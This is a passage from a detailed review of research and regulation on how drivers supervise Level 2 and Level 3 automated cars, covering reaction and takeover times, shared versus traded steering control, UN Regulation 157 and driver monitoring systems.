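Of the 30 people who had to hold the wheel, 28 were holding it 13.5 seconds before the obstacle, including at least seven of the nine who crashed. The 30 didn't steer any sooner than people who were free to let go. With groups this small, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but holding the wheel clearly wasn't enough to prevent every crash. The effect of the instructions is harder to judge, because all 76 people received them and more might have crashed without them.

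The timings suggest that the drivers who trusted the car noticed the problem but waited. High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same point, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before the obstacle. But the low-trust drivers steered 1.9 seconds before it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

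Trust can't be the whole explanation, since more than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle, and they acted almost as early as the low-trust ones. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had also paid little attention to the road during the half-hour before, although they were looking at the obstacle in the last seconds. In addition, drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into an inflatable car may well explain it by saying that they trusted the system. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association.

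Participants may also have been slower to act because they knew they were in a study, with a researcher in the back seat, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing very bad would happen. The exact crash rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on public roads. Even so, a striking number of people hit an obstacle of a kind they had heard about in their training.

Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers predict. As a car approaches an object, the object's image on the retina grows, slowly at first and then quickly. A person driving by hand brakes when the image grows faster than expected, but a person who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth because the braking would soon stop it. In an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), the car in front braked and adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond. Drivers using it braked later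 than those using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to wait because that system only holds a set speed.

### How much time waiting uses up

A simple example shows how little time this leaves. A car is travelling at 110 km/h (30.56 m/s) towards a stationary lorry, and hard braking slows it by 8 m/s². The stopping distance is

30.56² / (2 × 8) ≈ 58 m

At 110 km/h the car covers that distance in 1.9 seconds, so the brakes have to come on at least that long before it would reach the lorry.

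The car normally brakes when such a lorry is 4 seconds away, but this time it has failed to detect the lorry. If the driver needs 0.5 seconds to see that the car has not braked and 1 second to apply the brakes, braking starts with 2.5 seconds left, 0.6 seconds more than the minimum. If the car normally brakes at 3 seconds, the same driver starts braking with 1.5 seconds left and hits the lorry at about 51 km/h.

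| Car's usual braking point | Driver starts braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds away | 3.5 seconds away | Stops, with 1.6 seconds to spare |
| 4 seconds away | 2.5 seconds away | Stops, with 0.6 seconds to spare |
| 3.5 seconds away | 2 seconds away | Stops, with 0.1 seconds to spare |
| 3 seconds away | 1.5 seconds away | Hits the lorry at about 51 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds away | 1 second away | Hits the lorry at about 76 km/h |

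The reaction times are assumptions, but whatever their values, each tenth of a second by which the car normally brakes later leaves the driver a tenth of a second less to step in. A car whose very capable brakes and sensors let it safely brake late is therefore harder to supervise than a cautious one. A car that braked gently, at 2 m/s², would start 7.6 seconds away from the obstacle, and a driver who noticed that it hadn't would have plenty of time. Early braking doesn't help if another vehicle hides the obstacle until the last three seconds, as on the Volvo track.

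Real cars also vary in when they brake. If a car sometimes brakes with 5 seconds left and sometimes with 3, a driver who wants to be sure it has failed must wait until 3 seconds are left, which is too late to stop.

The safe policy is therefore to act before the car's usual braking point. If the car normally brakes at 3 seconds, the driver's foot has to start moving by 2.9 seconds. Nobody can tell by then whether the car will brake, so the driver in effect has to decide as if the automation weren't there.

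Always braking before the car does would lead to many needless interventions. If the car fails to brake in one approach out of 1,000, the driver will brake unnecessarily 999 times for each time it matters. Each needless intervention may switch the system off. The driver also never sees whether the car would have braked, and so learns nothing about its reliability. Few people would use a Level 2 system this way for long, and its benefit to them would be unclear.

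Moving a foot over the brake pedal without pressing it is a precaution with less downside, and almost none when the car does brake. If that cuts the time needed to brake from 1 second to 0.5, the driver of the car that normally brakes at 3 seconds can start with 2 seconds left and just stop in time. But it only helps drivers who recognise that the approach is risky and feel a need to prepare.

### Seeing a hazard in time but acting late

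*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) examined seeing a hazard separately from acting on it, using a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. In the experiment, 48 people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph (48 km/h), by hand and with a hands-off Level 2 system, in daylight and after dark. Each of the four drives lasted about nine minutes and contained six events. In three of them, a pedestrian crossed from the left or right, or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. The other three began the same way, but the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the car waited.

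People wore eye-tracking glasses, which showed when they first looked at each hazard. For the three real hazards, this was about the same whether they were driving or supervising, but supervisors braked or steered later. The times below are relative to the moment when the hazard became real, for example when the pedestrian stepped into the road:

| Hazard | First action, driving by hand | First action, Level 2 | Delay |
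|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Turning car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres in a second. The average supervisor still had time to stop for the pedestrian who stepped out from the left two seconds ahead of the car, but with much less margin than manual drivers had.

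At night, people spotted the pedestrian from the left about half a second later than by day, but they responded to real hazards no later. Automation did not delay people more at night than by day. All the sessions took place during office hours, so the experiment tested the effect of poor light but not of the sleepiness that often comes with night driving.

When a pedestrian walked up to the kerb and stopped, people driving by hand were much more likely to brake or steer away than people supervising the car. Supervisors mostly waited until the danger was real. Manual drivers often brake or steer when they don't need to, because easing off for a pedestrian who might step out has almost no downside.

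Lee and colleagues suggest that people expected the car to respond, as in the Volvo experiments. That would be surprising, because the researchers had told participants that the system could not detect any hazards, and an event came about once a minute. The experiment gave people other reasons to wait. They had to keep the system on as much as possible, braking switched it off, and their hands started off the wheel. The evidence for the delay is convincing, but the delay could come from reluctance to interrupt the automation as well as from trust in it.

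*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, and overestimated how ready they were to respond. This need not conflict with the Leeds result, since people can look at a pedestrian some time before recognising them as a danger.

### When the eyes no longer guide the hands

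Automated steering changes how drivers look at the road, even when they keep their eyes on it. In manual driving, people look back and forth between the road just ahead and the road further away, and use what they see to steer. Lee and colleagues describe how automated steering disrupts this link between looking and steering, because where the driver looks no longer affects where the car goes.

*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people look further ahead when the car steers, and follow each point on the road for a shorter time. The proposed explanation is that people turning the wheel can predict how the car will move, while people supervising lack that information and look further ahead to compensate. If so, looking further ahead is a sensible way to monitor the car, but it may prepare people poorly for steering it. In an experiment by Navarro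 and colleagues (2016), which the paper summarises, people whose car had been steering itself also looked further ahead. When they then had to steer round an obstacle, they swerved further and came closer to hitting it than people who had been steering all along.

Holding the wheel seems to help when the automated steering fails. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better...?*, found that after a silent failure, people holding the wheel took an average of 3.7 seconds to start steering, compared with 8.5 seconds for people with their hands off. Everyone holding the wheel acted before the car drifted over the lane boundary.

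The errors were different, which explains why this seems to contradict the Volvo result. When a car drifts, a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can make the small correction needed with little thought. When there is an obstacle ahead, the driver first has to conclude that the car won't deal with it, and holding the wheel doesn't speed that up. Pipkorn and colleagues themselves suggest that a driver with hands on the wheel might counter a sudden wrong turn by reflex.

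An average of 3.7 seconds would be far too slow for a car that veers out of its lane in half a second. People react faster when a failure is obvious, often within a second or two in laboratory tests, though their steering can take much longer to settle. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard, 2020) found that both the delay and the way people correct the steering depend on how severe the failure is and how much else is on the driver's mind.

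### Taking turns or steering together

Drivers might step in sooner if the car made it easier. With *traded control*, the car steers until the driver intervenes, and then the driver steers alone. With *haptic shared control*, both steer at the same time by applying force to the wheel. The driver feels the system turning the wheel and can go along with it or push against it without switching it off.

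The overtaking experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared the two. Twenty-four people, mostly students and researchers in Delft, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. They overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, at a fixed 50 km/h and without control of the pedals. Each person did four runs with each design, and in every run the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With traded control, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the system began to resume steering once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

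Drivers responded sooner with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a very large difference. They also needed less force, and their shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist was longer, by 0.35 standard deviations. The first figure probably overstates the benefit of shared control, because the researchers measured responses differently in the two modes. With shared control, a response began when the driver's force opposed the system's, so a driver already holding a slightly different line could register one almost at once. The time to collision doesn't have this problem, and the advantage on that measure was much smaller.

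Participants disliked the abrupt changes of control in the traded mode and the effort of readjusting afterwards. In both modes, some complained that the wheel pushed against what they wanted to do, and one felt less responsible with shared control because it seemed to force certain moves. People felt more in control on runs where they had reacted later, so a driver's sense of control is evidently a poor guide to how safely they are supervising. The researchers suggest that a large, late correction may feel more like being in charge than a small, early one.

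The experiment can't show how either design performs when failures are rare. Every run lasted under two minutes and included a failure, so people had good reason to be ready. They could also control only the steering, so they couldn't brake, which is the most common way to avoid a stationary lorry.

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), Abbink defends shared control, de Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. Abbink objects that traded control leaves the driver out of the loop until something goes wrong, then hands over everything at once. He cites a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues (2008) in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while all those with full automation ran off it.

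De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is very rare, and that shared control brings only small gains in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, it reduced the average distance from the middle of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but people drove faster with it (113 km/h against 106). The forces may also be too faint for drivers to tell whether the system is on. When the car and the driver conflict over what to do, such as whether to change lanes, they push against each other, and annoyed drivers may switch the system off.

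His strongest figures come from an experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020). He calculates that if automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and dangerously in 1%, there would be 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with the automation in full control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Collisions are more frequent with guidance because drivers get in the way of correct manoeuvres.

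This is a good argument for letting a car handle emergencies that it can recognise. It is a weak argument about supervision, because a Level 2 driver is there for the hazards the car has not recognised. When the automation in that experiment did nothing, traded control led to more collisions than shared control. (The traded version had disconnected the steering wheel, so drivers had no way to correct it.)

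Abbink's case is also incomplete. Petermeijer notes little evidence that physical involvement keeps people mentally involved, and a driver could end up "hands-on" but "mind-off". The Volvo drivers who crashed while holding the wheel make this a serious worry, although they were not sharing the steering. Shared steering also gives no direct sign that the car has failed to brake. An accelerator pedal that pushes back as the gap to the car ahead closes might give one. Abbink reports that such a pedal helps drivers respond to failures more quickly, though drivers in an early study found the force uncomfortable.

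Petermeijer argues that the choice depends on the road. Traded control suits simple, well-defined conditions in which the car can alert the driver long before they must take over, as a Level 3 car is supposed to. Shared control suits conditions in which the system's limits are unclear and the driver may have to correct it at any moment. By that reasoning, shared control better suits a Level 2 car that can fail without warning. This remains a hypothesis, since most of the evidence comes from simulators and few studies have compared the designs directly.

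Some production cars already let the driver adjust the car's position within its lane without switching off the automated steering. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the US insurers' safety institute (IIHS), describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. The Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver made such an adjustment, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped steering. The owners watched videos of a drive past a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Compared with the other owners, those whose own systems stayed on were 40% less likely to say they would drive past hands-free, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving.

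Most owners in both groups believed their system stayed on, so a correct understanding of the controls can't explain the difference. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become less willing to intervene when they have to keep reactivating the system. Owners of different brands may differ in other ways, and what people say about a video may not match what they do at 110 km/h. But if Mueller is right, a system that stays on after a small correction makes it easier for drivers to act before they know whether the car has made a mistake, because they don't have to reactivate it after a needless intervention.

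## Taking back control when a Level 3 car asks

A Level 3 car signals when it needs help and keeps driving while the user gets ready, which gives the user an advantage over a Level 2 driver who must step in without a request. But the Level 3 user may have spent the last half-hour reading, and then has only seconds to take in the traffic and start driving.

Suppose a car is travelling at 95 km/h, halfway between the UN's original 60 km/h limit for such systems and the present limit of 130 km/h. The user is reading on a tablet when the car detects roadworks and issues a takeover request. UN rules normally require the car to wait ten seconds for a response, and in that time it travels 264 metres.

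### From the signal to a steady car

The user first has to notice the signal to take over and understand it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways and similar roads. It requires the car to show a visual signal and add a sound, a vibration or both.

Next, the user has to stop reading and put the tablet somewhere. The car must switch off any film or game on its built-in displays as soon as it issues the request, but this rule doesn't cover the user's own phone or book.

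Then the user looks up and moves hands and feet back to the controls. How this unfolds depends on where the person was looking and what their hands were doing, according to road studies summarised by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

After looking up, the user has to rebuild situation awareness. Cones ahead are easy to see, but the user also needs to know whether a motorcycle is coming up in the next lane and how close a lorry behind is. That takes several looks, some in the mirrors. The user can then choose sensibly between braking, changing lanes and carrying on. After acting, the user has to steady the car, since the first turn of the wheel after a long break from steering may be too large.

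Most researchers measure takeover time from the request to the first deliberate steering or pedal input. This includes the time spent noticing the signal and putting down a tablet, but it can end before the user has understood anything about the traffic. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds and spends the next ten working out what is going on does better on this measure than someone who looks around for six seconds and then makes one smooth lane change.

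Researchers measure takeover quality as well as takeover time, for example by how hard people brake or swerve and how much room they leave around an obstacle. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) credits Zeeb and colleagues with showing that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover is safe, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well people take over. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* that a fast response can come with abrupt braking, a smaller safety margin or a large sideways movement.

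### Measured times and distances

Gold and colleagues (2013) ran one of the early studies of how quickly drivers retake control after an explicit request. Later results vary so much that a single average is of little use. In non-urgent conditions, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. They argue that researchers should report the whole distribution. This is clearly right for a safety rule, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to run out of time. However, a driver who took 25 seconds without urgency might have responded much faster in an emergency.

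The Virginia Tech review *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) cites an average of 5.6 seconds for non-urgent takeovers, from Dillmann and colleagues. It also cites Alms and Wagner's conclusion that seven seconds is adequate even for people busy with something else. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), also described in the review, people typically took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation switched off, and up to 40 seconds to control the car steadily. The reviewers attribute these long times partly to the automation switching off at unpredictable moments.

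Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) studied where people looked after a takeover on real roads. Bazilinskyy and colleagues reported that attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving.

At 95 km/h, these times correspond to the following distances:

| Measure | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest non-urgent takeover (Eriksson and Stanton) | 1.9 s | 50 m |
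| Average non-urgent takeover (Dillmann) | 5.6 s | 148 m |
| Notice judged adequate (Alms and Wagner) | 7 s | 185 m |
| Shortest normal wait before the car starts to stop by itself (UN) | 10 s | 264 m |
| Attention to the road ahead back to normal (Pipkorn) | at least 15 s | at least 396 m |
| Slowest non-urgent takeover (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.7 s | 678 m |
| Steady control (Merat) | up to 40 s | up to 1,056 m |

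Ten seconds is ample for an average first response, but at 95 km/h the car travels at least another 132 metres before the driver's attention to the road returns to normal. People don't necessarily drive dangerously for the whole 15 seconds, since someone who has just taken over has good reason to check the mirrors more than usual, which also takes their eyes off the road ahead. But a driver who is still catching up is poorly prepared for a sudden hazard, and the car may travel several hundred metres in that time.

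Studies that directly test the ten seconds disagree on whether it is long enough. Hua and colleagues report that Heinrich and colleagues (2025) found it adequate for a simple blocked road, while Kuehn and colleagues (2017) thought it might be too short for people who had been reading or using a tablet. The difference makes sense, because a simple blockage is easy to understand and a tablet takes time to put down.

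The reviewers conclude that no takeover time is universally accepted as safe. They suggest 12 to 15 seconds or more for demanding situations, but their final recommendation is that carmakers give at least ten. These figures are consistent only if ten seconds is a minimum that many situations should exceed. Ideally, they would like the notice to adapt to how absorbed the user is and how complicated the road is. A car can do this for a motorway exit, which it can predict minutes ahead. When a load falls off a lorry, it can't give more notice than its sensors allow, even if the user needs longer.

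### What slows people down and what speeds them up

In a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover time, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people responded sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they weren't holding a device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

Quicker takeovers should not count as an improvement when drivers act sooner because they have to. Hua and colleagues report evidence from Lin and colleagues (2020) that shorter notice leads to quicker but less effective takeovers. A simulator experiment that puts a broken-down car six seconds ahead will produce short takeover times. These show only that people will act within six seconds if they must, but a carmaker could wrongly cite them as evidence that six seconds is enough.

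Holding a device delays drivers in getting their hands back on the wheel, and what they are doing on it also affects the takeover. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that people listening to a novel had much better situation awareness during a takeover than people watching TikTok or playing games. Games imposed the greatest mental load. But listening also leaves the eyes free to glance at the road, so the difference in awareness may come partly from vision and partly from mental load.

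Dense traffic makes it harder to take over well because the driver has more to understand and less room to manoeuvre. Soares and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator experiments and found that a more complex scenario affected both response times and the quality of steering and speed control. Sleepiness also makes drivers less ready to take over, and a long, monotonous journey can bring it on through passive fatigue. Wang and colleagues reproduced this in their experiment by having people sit through 20 minutes of dull automated driving before each test.

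Practice shortens takeover time. Road studies by Dillmann and colleagues (2023) and Rydström and colleagues (2023), both cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, found that people got faster at responding over several rides. Hua's team recommend letting users practise takeovers in safe conditions until the response becomes partly automatic. Such practice should help with the early steps, such as putting things down and finding the controls. It is less likely to help with understanding the traffic, which is different every time, and a practised user might grab the wheel before looking properly.

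A more alarming signal can have the same weakness. El Jouhri and colleagues (2022) found that red lighting inside the car conveyed urgency and was associated with shorter reaction times but not with better takeovers. The lighting may even distract people, according to Hua and colleagues.

### From simulators to real roads

Most of these results come from simulators, where researchers can stage a dangerous event safely and repeat it exactly. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that people responded faster on the road than in a simulator. If that holds generally, simulator studies somewhat overestimate how long people take to respond. They may also overestimate how well people drive once they take over, since real traffic varies in ways that nobody programmed into the simulator.

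Road experiments often use a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is automated. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used one to study eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the left rear seat behind a dummy steering wheel and thought aloud. A screen showed the view from the windscreen, and two small monitors served as mirrors. The real driver sat in front, behind a board.

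In sessions averaging 73 minutes, the eight assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over. They also took over 43 times without a request, for instance when the car left too large a gap in the traffic. Several kept track of the free room around the car, which they called their "space cushion". They described the takeover as immediate and almost reflexive.

The researchers conclude that using a Level 3 system safely requires active monitoring, which makes Level 2 and Level 3 harder to distinguish. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the assessors judge driving for a living and had been told that their main task was to monitor the system and take over whenever they felt it necessary. Active monitoring was to be expected from them. The results do suggest what a very good user might do in the minutes before a request. But if a car is safe only when its user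 does this, it isn't doing what a Level 3 system is supposed to do.

### Different hazards and different mental loads

Being mentally busy may matter less than what is on the road. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) gave 38 drivers in a simulator spoken requests to take control. In half the events, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the other half, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Before each request, drivers had no extra task, held a conversation, or did a memory task, comparing each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

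The researchers measured how long it took from a driver's first input until the hazard was no longer a problem, because the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed it. These are the estimated averages:

| Task before the request | Pedestrian | Stopped or crashed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Conversation | 14.6 s | 7.7 s |
| Memory task | 15.1 s | 9.0 s |

The pedestrian added about six and a half seconds, while the tasks made no significant difference. Drivers also varied their speed more and braked harder for the pedestrian than for the wrecked car. Azimi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the pedestrian would move again.

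These figures are measured from the first input, so they are not takeover times, and a task that delayed that input by two seconds would not change them. The two hazards also called for different manoeuvres, which alone could explain much of the gap. The pedestrian case has limited relevance to cars approved under Regulation 157, which may use their Level 3 systems only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

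More surprisingly, drivers who only had to watch reported a higher mental workload in the pedestrian event than those doing the memory task. They rated mental demand at 3.9 on average, compared with 2.7, and reported more effort and frustration. Their wrist sensors also recorded more of the small changes in skin conductance that indicate arousal, about 4.9 per event compared with 2.0.

Watching an automated car and waiting for something to happen was apparently more taxing than doing a defined mental task. The researchers suggest that passive monitoring keeps people in unfocused anticipation, while the tasks gave them something to concentrate on. They also raise the possibility that drivers given a task expected a takeover and neglected the task to watch the road, in which case they were supervising too.

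Either way, the result counts against assuming that an idle user is the readiest to take over. But it would be a mistake to extend it to phones and films, because both tasks in the experiment used only hearing and speech, and left the user's eyes on the road and hands free. A user with a tablet has to look back at the road and free their hands.

### A reminder before the request

Some designers want to split the warning in two, with an early signal to get ready and a later one to take over. The first would give drivers time to finish a sentence and look up, but if it comes very early, it may lose its urgency or teach them to ignore it.

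Wang and colleagues tested the smell of peppermint in a simulator where every takeover request was a beep. One condition had no scent. In the other two, an experimenter was cued to spray peppermint either at the moment of the beep or three seconds before it. Participants reported noticing the smell in 8 of 13 trials when the cue coincided with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when it came earlier.

The experiment can't show whether reminders help. Technical problems left 33 usable trials out of a planned 54, from 18 people, and each version had its own driving scenario, so any difference could be due to the scenario. The researchers acknowledge this and call the work exploratory. In their pilot test, people noticed the scent about three seconds after it was sprayed, so an "early" spray would have reached the user at about the same time as the beep, and the study hardly tested a reminder that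 people notice in advance.

Sound or vibration would be easier to time than a smell. Reminders are most practical for events the car can predict well ahead, such as the end of the mapped route, but those are the takeovers for which people already have the most time.

### What the rules require during a takeover

UN Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets its timing according to the cause. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that it can still stop before the exit or other event if the user never responds. For an unplanned event, such as heavy rain or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must also issue one immediately if it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation.

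The car must keep driving throughout, and though it may slow down, it may not normally stop. Within four seconds it must make the warning stronger and, unless it is stationary, add something the user can feel, such as a vibration. If the user still hasn't taken over, the car must begin a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning the manoeuvre, but in a severe failure it may begin at once.

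The ten seconds are the time before the car starts to stop by itself, though they are often described as the time a user has before a crash. If the car detected the roadworks from only 150 metres away, it would reach them in under six seconds at 95 km/h. It would have to brake for them itself, because the regulation requires an active system to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates.

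A user can also take control well before the ten seconds are up, which may be the weakest part of the arrangement. During a request, the system may switch off once the user is holding the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive. One sign of attention is enough: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning the head towards the driving task. Someone who looks up and grips the wheel after two seconds can be driving with eight seconds of notice unused, and a longer notice period would not help them. The car can check where the user is looking, but not whether they have seen a hazard such as a motorcycle.

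Once the system is off, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. This makes it clearer who is driving, which matters because drivers on real roads have been confused about the car's mode after leaving Level 3 (Kim et al., 2025). The car is allowed to keep correcting the steering for a while, gradually reducing its help, which could make it easier for the driver to steady the car in the last stage of the takeover.

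British law uses similar terms. *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), the first part of the Automated Vehicles Act, defines a transition demand as a demand to take control by the end of a "transition period". The definition does not specify the period's length in seconds. The UN text is not final. In May 2026, the UK proposed changes to it, including a requirement that manufacturers report critical incidents to the authority that approves the car, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend GRVA/2026/13* (2026).

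Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems on certain roads. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle-rules forum adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new rules also cover cars with a fallback user, although both that report and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) present them as being about fully autonomous cars. A parallel global technical regulation covers the same subject.

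*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-software company AUTOCRYPT, describes two classes of feature under the UN rules. One needs a fallback user, who must resume control when asked, and the other is designed to work without one. In the first class, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available, or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

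Checking that the user is ready before handing over control could solve the problem of users taking over too soon, but only if the check covers more than whether they are looking ahead with their hands on the wheel. Nobody has a good measure of whether a person has understood the traffic, so carmakers will probably rely on signs of readiness much like those in Regulation 157.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as running motor sport, welcomed the rules but argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also argues that the fallback user's role should be clear and the same across different sets of rules. A user who thinks they may be blamed for whatever happens during the ten seconds has a reason to take control before they are ready.

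China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars takes effect on 1 July 2027. It will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Beijing Review's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft global technical regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to the minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

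### If nobody responds

A user may be asleep, ill or out of the seat. Hua and colleagues list sleeping and leaving the driver's seat among the misuses researchers have documented. J3016 doesn't guarantee that a Level 3 car will stay safe in such cases, but the UN rules require the car to act.

Under UN Regulation 157, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may briefly brake more sharply to rouse the user. At 95 km/h, stopping at 4 m/s² takes 6.6 seconds and 87 metres. Including the ten seconds of waiting, the car stops about 16.6 seconds and 351 metres after the request. If a handover is planned before a motorway exit, the car therefore has to request it at least that far ahead, and further if it brakes more gently.

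The user can still take over while the car is slowing. A user who takes 12 seconds is late under the regulation, but the main effect is that the car is moving more slowly. After 25.7 seconds, the slowest time that Eriksson and Stanton recorded, the car may already have stopped.

The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, such as on the hard shoulder, and change lanes to get there if it can do so safely. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. It normally waits at least three seconds after starting the stopping manoeuvre before changing lanes, and it uses an indicator instead of the hazard lights during the change. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes this way, presumably because a stationary car is much more dangerous on a fast-moving motorway than in a traffic jam.

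The first Level 3 cars on sale worked at low speeds and differed in what they did if the user didn't take back control. Mercedes's Drive Pilot gave the user ten seconds, with red lights on the steering wheel, a chime and a tightening seat belt, then stopped in its lane and called the emergency services. BMW's system also stopped in its lane. Honda's could move to the outermost lane, or to the hard shoulder if there was one. Hua and colleagues say Honda's system had no fixed time limit for the user's response.

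Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car can't move again until someone drives it by hand, and the user can't turn the system back on without restarting the car. If the car stops in a live lane with an unresponsive person inside, that person's safety depends on the drivers behind avoiding the car, even with its lights flashing.

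## Checking that the driver is watching

Under UN rules, a Level 2 system may start steering only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor whether they are engaged in driving. A driver monitoring system measures the driver's hand, head and eye positions, and the car treats certain positions as signs of attention. Because this check is indirect, it can miss daydreaming or trigger a warning when the driver is paying attention.

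### What the sensors measure

The oldest checks use the steering wheel. A torque sensor measures the small twisting forces from the driver's hands. On a straight road, a relaxed driver may apply almost no force and get a reminder to hold the wheel despite already doing so. A touch-sensitive rim avoids this problem because it responds to contact rather than force. Neither sensor detects whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in the other hand.

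Wheel sensors can also be easy to fool. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) writes that in some cars a weight on the wheel is enough. Mütze, the automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, says the older European rules in UN Regulation 79 required only a check that the driver's hands were on the wheel. The first warning could come after 15 seconds with hands off the wheel and the first sound after 30, and the system switched itself off after a minute, by which time a car at 120 km/h has travelled two kilometres.

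Newer cars add a camera, usually on the steering column or near the mirror. A lamp lights the driver's face with infrared, which people can't see, so the camera also works at night. Software finds the eyes, nose and mouth and uses their arrangement to work out which way the head is pointing. It also locates the pupils to estimate gaze, often comparing their position with the lamp's reflection on the eye. Drooping eyelids can show that the driver is sleepy.

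Some sunglasses block infrared, low sun can wash out the image, and a hand or hat brim can hide the eyes. The system can then use head direction instead, as UN rules allow, but people can look down at a phone while hardly moving their heads. Glances at a phone held near the top of the wheel are hard to detect even when the camera has a clear view of the eyes. If the phone is 70 centimetres from the eyes and 10 centimetres below the line of sight to the road, the eyes turn down by only about 8 degrees to read it, which leaves little margin for a camera that misjudges gaze by 5 degrees.

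IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) recommends monitoring drivers through a combination of a camera, their own small steering adjustments, and how quickly they respond to reminders. Response time is the most interesting of these because it tests whether the driver reacts to something, while the others mostly record posture.

### Eyes forward, mind elsewhere

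Where a driver is looking does not show what they are thinking about. UNECE concedes this in the introduction to Regulation 171, which describes monitoring systems as "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The systems check for physical signs, so a driver who faces the road while planning dinner counts as engaged. Most of the people who drove into an obstacle they were looking at on Volvo's test track also counted as engaged.

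Supervising an automated car can make people less alert in ways that their gaze may not reveal. DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020), in *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle*, describe a simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues with 168 participants. For 30 minutes, one group steered along a curving road in gusty wind while the other supervised a fully automated car. Everyone then drove manually for four minutes, expecting an emergency. The supervisors crashed more often. Both groups were tired, but only the supervisors had become less alert.

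If the driver has made no input for a long time, Regulation 171 requires the car to have some way to assess whether they are disengaged, for example by checking for drowsiness. That might catch a driver who is nodding off, but probably not one who is wide awake and thinking about work.

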